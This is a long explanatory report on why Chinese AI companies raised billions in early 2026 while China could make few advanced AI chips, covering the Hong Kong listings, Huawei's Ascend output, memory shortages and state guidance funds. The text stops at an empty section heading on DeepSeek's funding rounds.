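# The funding surge in Chinese AI in early 2026 and the shortage of advanced chips

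## What the New York Times reported and what was raised

In the first weeks of 2026, Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies raised billions of dollars from investors, while Chinese factories could make only a small fraction of the advanced chips the industry needed. Meaghan Tobin reported on both in the New York Times on February 14, 2026, in *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough*. She wrote that the state and private investors were putting in large sums. Shares in Alibaba, an e-commerce group with a large cloud-computing business, had risen by more than 94% in 2025, and two young AI companies had raised over $1 billion between them by selling shares in Hong Kong in January.

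It is unclear what the new money can buy if chips are scarce, because AI companies spend so much of their money on computing. Zhipu, one of the two companies that sold shares, spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, including 1.15 billion on computing services, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

### The companies

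Zhipu and MiniMax, the two companies in the Times article, are model developers, meaning they mainly build large AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Zhipu, legally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. It sells mainly to businesses, many of which run its models on their own machines. MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in 2021. Its backers include Alibaba and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, according to the law firm Maples Group. In 2025 it earned most of its revenue from apps such as Hailuo AI, which makes videos, and 73% of its total revenue came from outside mainland China. Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek are also model developers, but had not listed on a stock exchange.

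Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are much bigger. They own large data centers, rent out computing power and build their own AI models. According to the Asia Society, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had about 163 million monthly users in early 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen app had more than 100 million. Biren and Iluvatar, two Shanghai companies, design AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations of AI models. They hope to replace the US company Nvidia, the world leader in such chips.

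### Why the money needs chips

To train a model, a developer starts with a vast set of numbers and uses chips to adjust them repeatedly, drawing on huge quantities of text, images or computer code, until the model's outputs are good. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months before the product earns anything. Running the model, which engineers call inference, also requires chips every time a customer asks a question or sets the model a task. The computing power used for both is called compute. A developer whose product succeeds therefore needs more compute and has to keep paying for it after training ends.

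US and allied export controls limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so a Chinese company with cash cannot just order the best chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened these controls by deciding to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its best AI chips, to selected Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales (Michigan Public, 2025). Eleven months later, *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) described new US rules that would tighten them by restricting Chinese access to both advanced chips and data centers abroad. By then Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays.

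In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, Zhipu's management reported that demand for computing power began to exceed supply in February 2026, the month after the company listed.

### The January share sales

A stock market listing, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company receives the money paid for new shares. After that, investors mostly trade the shares among themselves, so a rising price makes shareholders richer but gives the company no cash. Alibaba's 94% gain reflected what investors expected. It did not directly provide money for chips, and at most it made further fundraising easier.

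Zhipu began trading on January 8. It sold 37,419,500 shares at HK$116.20 each, raising about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million). Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, called it the world's first listing of a large model developer. Eleven cornerstone investors, institutions that commit before the general sale opens, bought more than HK$2.98 billion of the shares, over two-thirds of the total. Small investors applied for over a thousand times the shares set aside for them. The price dipped below HK$116.20 on the first morning, and the bank managing the sale bought 722,600 shares at or just under that level to steady it, as Knowledge Atlas Technology later disclosed. The shares went on to rise about 13% that day.

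Published figures for Zhipu's proceeds differ. Caixin gave HK$4.17 billion, which appears to be the amount after costs, while the amount before costs was HK$4.35 billion. On February 4 the underwriters used their over-allotment option, a right to have the company issue about 15% more shares at the original price. That raised the total before costs to HK$5.0 billion.

MiniMax followed on January 9 and had the easier debut. Strong demand let it enlarge the sale from about 25.4 million shares to 29.2 million, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*, and charge HK$165 a share, the top of its range. MiniMax's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) gives the exact count as 29,197,600 shares, sold for about HK$4.8 billion. On the first day of trading, the share price roughly doubled and the underwriters exercised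 their option to buy extra shares, raising gross proceeds to HK$5.54 billion. Including the extra shares, the two developers together raised about HK$10.5 billion, or $1.35 billion.

The chip designers had listed first. Biren raised HK$5.58 billion ($717 million) at HK$19.60 a share, more than either developer's initial sale, as The Star's *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported. Its shares jumped 76% on their debut on January 2, even though Biren has been on a US trade restriction list since 2023, so exporters need a government license to ship to it, and it lost 1.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026). With Iluvatar's listing, the four companies raised HK$17.7 billion ($2.3 billion) in two weeks, probably also after costs, according to Caixin's *Global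 Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026).

The funding of Biren and Iluvatar is easier to explain than that of Zhipu and MiniMax. A shortage of Nvidia's products gives Chinese chip designers customers who have no other supplier. Two other Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, had already raised a combined 11.5 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025. Model developers get no such direct benefit from the shortage, which raises their costs and leaves them unable to serve some customers.

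The timing of the listings depended partly on stock exchange rules, as well as on enthusiasm. Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules provides a special route for technology companies that are not yet profitable, and the four companies began trading only about three weeks after their hearings. Zhipu had first prepared to list in Shanghai but switched to Hong Kong in December, after China's securities regulator had not responded to its plan.

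Other developers stayed private and raised money in venture rounds, selling new shares to a small group of investors at a negotiated price. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had just closed a round worth more than $500 million, which left it with over 10 billion yuan in cash. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, argued in a letter to staff on December 31, 2025 that private markets were still the more efficient source of money for an AI startup. StepFun also closed a private round in January.

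### How long the money lasts

These are large sums for companies of this size, but the companies spend them quickly. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue of 724 million yuan. At that rate, the gross proceeds of its listing, about 4.5 billion yuan, would pay for about seventeen months of research. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company spent $297 million on research in the first half of 2026, more than the $253 million it spent in all of 2025. That July, MiniMax sold another HK$9.54 billion of shares and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. Together, these sales came to nearly three times what it had raised in January.

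Capital spending, which is money spent on lasting assets such as data centers and chips, can be a very misleading guide to how much compute a model developer needs. Zhipu's capital spending fell by 84% in 2025, to 75 million yuan, even though its need for compute was growing fast. The company had switched from mainly leasing equipment, which counts as capital spending, to buying most of its compute as a service, which does not.

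Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. A cloud company that earns $10 billion in cash from its operations and spends $12 billion on data centers has a free cash flow of minus $2 billion. It must draw on savings or borrow, even if it reports a healthy profit.

Annualized recurring revenue is current income from subscriptions and usage, scaled up to a full year. MiniMax's passed $150 million, or about $12.5 million a month, around the time the company reported 2025 revenue of $79 million, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million*. That pace can change, and MiniMax exceeded it, with revenue of $116.6 million in the first six months of 2026.

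### Three flows of money

The largest number in the Times article, $150 billion, is an estimate of what China spent on its chip industry over about a decade, including on factories and their machinery. It is unrelated to the January listings. Much of the effort is funded through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which the state started in 2014. The fund's third phase alone came to more than 344 billion yuan ($47.1 billion), according to Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry*. The Times figure may well be too low, because private and government-linked companies have put in tens of billions of dollars more, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push*.

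Investment in model developers is far smaller. Zhipu and MiniMax raised $1.35 billion, less than a hundredth of the Times figure, and that money pays for researchers and compute rather than chip factories. Biren's and Iluvatar's proceeds fall between these two kinds of investment. Investors bought their shares in the same few weeks and in much the same mood, but the money goes into designing chips.

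Large cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also spend on data centers. They can fund this from the profits of older businesses or by borrowing, so it doesn't appear in lists of January deals. In May 2026 Alibaba's chief executive signaled that its capital spending would rise further, according to a headline on the South China Morning Post's *Semiconductors* page. Zhipu and MiniMax buy compute from outside suppliers, so some of their shareholders' money becomes revenue for cloud providers and may help pay for new data centers. Adding the developers' fundraising to the cloud companies' spending therefore risks counting the same money twice.

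### Four explanations

Observers have explained the combination of plentiful money and scarce chips in four ways. Some say the shortage attracted the money, because the Chinese government considers dependence on foreign chips dangerous and pays to end it. Others say investors were backing companies that had learned to build good models and win customers with few chips. Skeptics say enthusiasm for a handful of AI stocks had pushed prices well beyond what the businesses justified. A fourth group doubts that money was plentiful, since Chinese AI companies had far less to spend than their US rivals and were short of cash as well as chips.

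## How few advanced AI chips China could make

The Times article included an estimate by Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Fist expected Chinese firms to make 2% as many AI chips as foreign firms in 2026, and one-seventieth as much memory capacity.

Huawei, the telecoms and smartphone company, is also China's largest designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Nvidia pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture the chips it designs, while Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC prints less dense circuits than TSMC and probably loses more of its chips to defects. Chinese memory makers also produce very little of the fast memory that AI chips need, which was the tightest limit on production in 2026.

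### Printing the circuits

Factories make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. In a process called lithography, a machine uses light to print patterns on the wafer, layer after layer. The patterns become transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area, so a chip of the same size can do more calculation. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and export controls keep them out of China.

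SMIC uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength, so it prints a single layer in several passes to get fine patterns. Each extra pass takes machine time, costs money and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and computing power. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, fits about 224 million.

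Both manufacturers are improving, and Epoch AI expects the twofold difference to last through 2030 because China probably won't have advanced lithography machines of its own before then. SMIC's 7-nanometer chips are comparable to those TSMC released in 2018, according to DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, told DW that China might need "a decade or so" to catch up.

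### Defects

A designer can make up for sparse circuits by using more silicon, but large chips are harder to make. Dust and printing errors scatter flaws across a wafer, which the factory cuts into pieces called dies, and a single flaw can ruin a die. If flaws fall at random, with an average of D per square millimeter, the share of dies of area A without a flaw is e^(−AD), which shrinks quickly as the dies get bigger.

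Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimeters. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same density of flaws. The 70% is an assumption, but the arithmetic helps explain why Huawei switched to smaller dies for its AI chips. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two dies of about 665 square millimeters, many of which reportedly came from TSMC despite the controls. The 2026 Ascend 950 depends more on SMIC and combines two dies of only about 400 square millimeters. At the same density of flaws, about 35% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones.

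Huawei accepted less powerful chips so that it could get more of them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire noted that Huawei's new chip would be less powerful than its old one. McGuire took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers.

Even so, SMIC could probably have made more processors than Huawei was able to use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would reach about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A third of that capacity would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a year, and all of it would be enough for tens of millions.

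### Memory

When a chatbot writes an answer, its chips repeatedly read the model's numbers from memory, and a chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Most leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between the memory and the processor each second. To increase it, manufacturers stack memory dies, place the stack right beside the processor and connect the two with thousands of tiny wires.

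South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron supply Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce it in volume. Epoch AI uses a forecast in which CXMT goes from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, which means much of that growth would come too late for chips finished in 2026.

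Huawei responded by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a request, in which the model reads the user's text. This stage does many calculations on each piece of data it fetches, so slower memory slows it down less. The 950PR moves 1.6 trillion bytes a second, half as much as the 910C. It probably uses a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large amounts, which Epoch AI infers from the chip's specifications and what appears to be a photograph of the chip. The 950DT handles the second stage, writing the answer. It uses the scarce HBM and moves 4 trillion bytes a second.

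Foreign memory made up much of the rest. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of HBM before the restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains of its share in 2026. Epoch AI also allows for smuggling, based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, but describes that part of its estimate as highly speculative.

### From chips to computing power

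Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Because the chips differ so much in computing power, Epoch converts both totals into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. The Ascend 950 can perform 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.505 of an H100. The Ascend 910C cannot use that format directly, but on sixteen-bit numbers, which are more precise, it is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100.

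The table applies these values to Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei will make.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |

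The rows add up to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI reports from its fuller model. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per chip, compared with 0.59 per Huawei chip. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total is just under 4% of Nvidia's. The share is 6% at the extreme of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei.

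Foreign memory accounts for roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in the table. Without it, Huawei's share would be about 2%. The share is about 0.5% if one counts only chips with Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects that figure to reach only about 1% in 2028. This measure leaves out chips like the 950PR, which Huawei could keep making after its foreign memory is gone but which suit fewer tasks.

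Fist's 2% compares all Chinese firms with all foreign ones, while Epoch AI's 4% compares only Huawei with Nvidia. By McGuire's rough figures for 2025, Google's chips would add about a third to Nvidia's computing power, and those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would add about an eighth to Huawei's. Including both would lower Epoch AI's 4% to a little over 3%. Fist presumably adjusted for computing power rather than simply counting chips, since Huawei alone makes a quarter as many as Nvidia. The two estimates almost agree on memory, as Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei.

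These figures cover only the chips China could make, so they exclude the chips that Chinese companies import and the compute they rent abroad.

### Paper performance

H100-equivalents are calculated from manufacturers' stated top speeds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and warns that counting operations per second is not enough. Actual speed also depends on memory, the connections between chips, and software.

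Most of these corrections are unfavorable to Huawei. McGuire notes that researchers at DeepSeek found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 76% on paper. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The software that developers need for Chinese chips is prone to bugs and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Software can matter as much as the chip itself. In one test of an Nvidia system, changing only the program that ran the model raised output per chip almost fivefold.

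How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's also depends on the number format. The Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, about as many as an H100 performs on eight-bit ones. This is probably why Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. Both can be right, depending on whether a model still works well with less precise four-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B300, however, is further ahead of the Ascend 950 in four-bit arithmetic, where it is nearly seven times as fast, than in eight-bit, where it is about five times as fast.

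Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which is often the more useful measure for running models. Epoch AI estimates the total bandwidth of chips with Chinese HBM at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Huawei's software could also improve, because the difficulty of getting Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to work on Ascend and report its faults. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei's developer community was still small in September 2026, with 5,270 active each month.

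### Whether the gap will close

McGuire forecast in December 2025 that the gap between US and Chinese chips would widen. The best US chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He did not expect Huawei to make up the difference by producing more chips. His middle case assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Huawei's total output would then have under 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 1% by 2027. When he doubled those production figures, the share still fell from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

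McGuire, who was arguing against selling the H200 to China, underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. He considered 800,000 chips in 2025 an aggressive assumption because it was twice the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now believes that Huawei made that many. Output nearly doubled again in 2026. Huawei relied partly on foreign memory and foreign processors to make these chips, though, and Nvidia was also growing quickly, so Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's stayed at about the level McGuire had predicted.

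Huawei's plans have also become more ambitious. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025 scheduled an Ascend 960 for 2027, twice as fast as the 950, and a 970 for 2028, twice as fast again. A year later Huawei brought the dates forward. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) reports that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold. Huawei is redesigning the chips to do more with low-precision numbers, which does not require denser circuits.

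The earlier launch affects the forecasts. Epoch AI also expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027, but that seems to compare Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. By Epoch AI's own figures, Rubin would be only about nine times as fast as a 960 that merely met the original plan. But Huawei must still make the chips, and it admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

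Over the next few years, the main obstacle is likely to shift from the supply of HBM toward the performance of Huawei's chips. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per unit of memory, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand and waste less. But it expects Nvidia's advantage per unit of memory to grow to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

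In the longer term, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, a method of stacking one layer of processor circuits on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports that the first phone chip made this way fits 54% more transistors. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger. A stack works only if both dies work, and in the earlier example of defects, half the stacks of phone processors would work but only about 1% of stacks of the largest dies would. Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack processors in 2028. Forecasts that far ahead depend on factories that nobody has built yet. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most about 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

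### Larger systems and cheaper chips

Huawei's best argument is that it can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost as one machine. The comparable Nvidia system has 72 chips. Each Nvidia chip is about three times as powerful as a 910C, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so it delivers almost double the computing power, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. It also draws nearly four times as much electricity, according to Tom's Hardware, or about twice as much per calculation. This matters less in China than in the United States. The market research firm ICIS, cited by DW, expects China to have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030.

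Huawei said in September that it had shipped more than 1,000 systems of linked chips to over 370 customers, but did not say how many chips each contained. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that linking chips in this way is narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. That is plausible for a single data center, but linking chips does not increase the number available. Huawei's next system is designed for 8,192 chips, and Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill only about 180 of them. In a system that large, chips far apart must also share slower connections, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this reduces speed.

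The gap is also narrower per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, about half its advantage per chip, and the same bandwidth per dollar. But The Straits Times reported that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. If the $20,000 refers to the old price, Nvidia now offers 5.4 times as much calculation per dollar and 1.6 times as much bandwidth. Chinese companies cannot buy the B300 directly, so for them the price increase is mainly another sign of how scarce Huawei's chips are.

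### The Horinger data center

Production estimates involve a lot of guesswork, and buildings are easier to check. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so they counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much power each building could use. They used the buildings' opening dates to work out which Ascend chips Huawei had probably installed. Blurred fans and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower suggested that three buildings were running.

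The site has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, although anything from 36,000 to 141,000 would fit the evidence. That probably makes it one of the largest AI data centers in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A country with many medium-sized centers could still have a lot of compute, but companies that train the largest models want their chips in one place.

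Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site has cost about $6.4 billion so far. That is nearly five times what Zhipu and MiniMax together raised in January. A fourth building should open in late December 2026 and another in early 2028, which would bring the site to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, far fewer than Colossus 2 has today.

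## The view that the chip shortage drew in state money

On this view, the shortage helped cause the funding. Each time Washington tightened its export controls, self-sufficiency became more urgent and Beijing spent more on it. SMIC's defects and CXMT's small output of HBM may lead a private investor to put money elsewhere, but they give a government that fears losing its foreign suppliers a reason to spend more, even at a loss.

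The timing of one fund fits this view especially well. In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chips, two Chinese ministries set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for young AI companies, according to Leia Wang's August 2026 ChinaTalk article, *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Wang drew partly on interviews in China with venture capitalists, startup employees and former staff of state-owned companies.

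### The national funds

The Big Fund gets most of its money from the Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank, and uses it to buy shares in companies throughout the chip supply chain. Its first phase backed SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and equipment and materials suppliers such as NAURA. Two newer national funds also cover AI.

| Fund | Started | Size in yuan | Main purpose |
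|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 billion | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Big Fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | Young companies in all parts of AI |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion | Young companies in chips, AI and other favored fields |

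The Big Fund's three phases total 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. Adding the national AI fund to this total would count some money twice, because part of its capital came from the Big Fund's third phase.

The dates only partly support the view. The Big Fund began eight years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so the government was already worried about depending on foreign chips when Chinese companies could still buy them. Wang links the second phase to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and the third to the launch of ChatGPT. Both events suggested that China was behind in AI, which is a different worry from a shortage of chips. But the second phase started in the year Washington put Huawei on a trade restriction list, so both worries may have played a part. Officials can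 hardly have designed the national AI fund in a few days, and they were probably responding to several years of controls.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, traces government venture funds back to 2005. Officials created an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018, and China's national AI plan of 2017 directed this system toward AI. The controls of October 2022 then seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI, though their effect was modest at first because companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But ChatGPT came out the following month, and economic growth in 2022 fell to 3.1%, one of the lowest rates in at least four decades. Beijing therefore had three reasons to spend on technology at once, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each one mattered. The controls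 probably made the spending larger and more urgent, but the state would have paid for chips and AI without them.

### From ministry to company

A government guidance fund is a state investment fund that is supposed to attract other investors' money into industries the government favors. Ministries rarely choose the companies themselves. The 100 billion yuan venture fund works like this:

1. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and the Ministry of Finance set up a national fund company.
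2. The national company puts money into three regional funds, one for the area around Beijing, one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and one for the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Each has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan.
3. The regional funds put money into smaller funds, which private venture capital firms usually run.
4. The private firms buy shares in companies.

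The government hopes its 100 billion yuan will bring in a trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over the fund's lifetime. By August 2026 the regional funds had signed more than 25 deals in fields including AI, chips, quantum technology and drugs.

Each layer adds its own conditions. National funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move on. They often require a company to put some of the money back into the local economy, which can push the company toward quick, visible projects. The private firms have short deadlines too, and most Chinese venture contracts let investors demand their money back if a company misses its targets. Wang concludes that by the time the money reaches a company, investors may want returns within three to five years. That schedule is poorly suited to advanced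 chips, where Rühlig thought China might need a decade to catch up.

The system lets the government influence far more money than it spends. When Beijing names a priority, provinces rewrite the goals of their own funds and private investors tend to follow. Some private investment in Chinese AI is therefore partly a result of state policy, even in deals that involve no state fund. This makes the view hard to refute, because almost any investment in a favored industry can count as a response to that policy.

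### Why 7.7 trillion yuan is not money spent

Chinese guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital at the end of 2024, according to a count by the research firm Zero2IPO that Wang cites. That is more than ten times the three phases of the Big Fund combined. The count adds up the registered capital of 2,178 funds, which is the amount their investors have agreed to pay in. Fund managers usually collect the money later, as they find companies to invest in. A fund with registered capital of 10 billion yuan would add 10 billion to the total even if its investors had paid in only 4 billion and its managers had invested only 2 billion.

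The total probably also counts some money more than once. When a national fund puts a billion yuan into a regional fund, that billion is part of the capital of both. About 1.3 trillion yuan belongs to funds for public-private infrastructure projects. The other 2,023 funds had so far been promised 6.44 trillion yuan, more than a third less than their target of 10.39 trillion.

Nearly a quarter of the money that guidance funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to companies connected with AI. This is a share of actual investments, so it can't be used to estimate state spending on AI from the 7.7 trillion yuan figure, which mostly records intentions.

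The government also has less room to spend than these totals suggest. Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026), in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, describe slowing growth and rising pressure on public finances. Beijing has responded by merging guidance funds and controlling them more tightly. The report warns that supporting more industries could weaken the effect on each. But advanced chips are among the fields where China depends most on foreign technology, so they are unlikely to lose support first.

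### The retreat of foreign investors

State funds also became more important because other investors left. Foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs helped finance the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Deals with foreign participants fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to about 20% by 2023. Funds that raise and invest US dollars accounted for nearly 14% of the money raised for Chinese venture capital in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

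US policy contributed to this. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. The rules took effect in January 2025, and by then many international firms had already split off their Chinese businesses, shrunk them or left. Biden signed the order too late for it to explain much of the fall between 2018 and 2023. Wang attributes the earlier decline to growing tension between the two countries.

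The Chinese government also drove away private money. New rules on asset management in 2018 restricted the largest source of domestic private funding. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, investigated other internet companies and forced the ride-hailing company DiDi to give up its New York listing. The US government threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges in a dispute over audits. Venture investors make money by selling their shares, often after a listing, so these events made Chinese startups less attractive to both Chinese and foreign investors.

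By 2024 state-owned investors provided 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds, but total fundraising that year fell to its lowest level in almost a decade. The state's share was high partly because the total had shrunk, so it does not show that the government replaced all the money that foreign and private investors had withdrawn.

Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (May 2026) reported that new capital for private funds still came mainly from state-backed investors as fundraising recovered, although some dollar investors had started to look at China again.

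### The January listings

The share sales of Zhipu and MiniMax fit this pattern much less well. The cornerstone investors, whom a company must name, are the best indication of who bought the shares.

MiniMax had 14 cornerstone investors, who together took about HK$2.7 billion of shares, more than half of the original sale. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* lists Alibaba, the Hong Kong investment firm Aspex, the Chinese fund manager E Fund, Eastspring Investments and South Korea's Mirae Asset among them. The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* (2026) adds the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, International Data Group and Perseverance Asset Management. None of these eight is a Chinese government guidance fund.

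Foreign institutions also bought shares in the general sale, including Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the manager of Norway's oil fund and the British firms Baillie Gifford and Schroders, according to PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO*. More than 460 institutions bid for over 70 times the shares available to them. Much of the state money in MiniMax's listing seems to have come from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Norway. The foreign investors who had withdrawn from Chinese startups were evidently still willing to buy shares in Hong Kong, which they can sell far more easily than stakes in startups.

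State-owned investors could have played a larger part at Zhipu, which came out of a public university and sells mainly to businesses in China. Its 11 cornerstone investors put in HK$2.98 billion. Even if all of that had come from the Chinese state, which is very unlikely, it would be 28% of the HK$10.5 billion the two developers raised. State-owned institutions may have bought more in the general sale, but small investors and foreign funds were competing for the same shares.

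Policy may have mattered more through its indirect effects. The Star reported that Beijing's support for AI was encouraging companies to raise money sooner, and that investors wanted shares in possible "national champions". State money in venture funds may also have helped Chinese AI startups survive the lean years before 2025. These effects are hard to measure. Direct state funding can explain only a minor part of the January sales, and a fund manager in Edinburgh had no reason to invest in order to make China independent of Nvidia.

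### DeepSeek's two rounds

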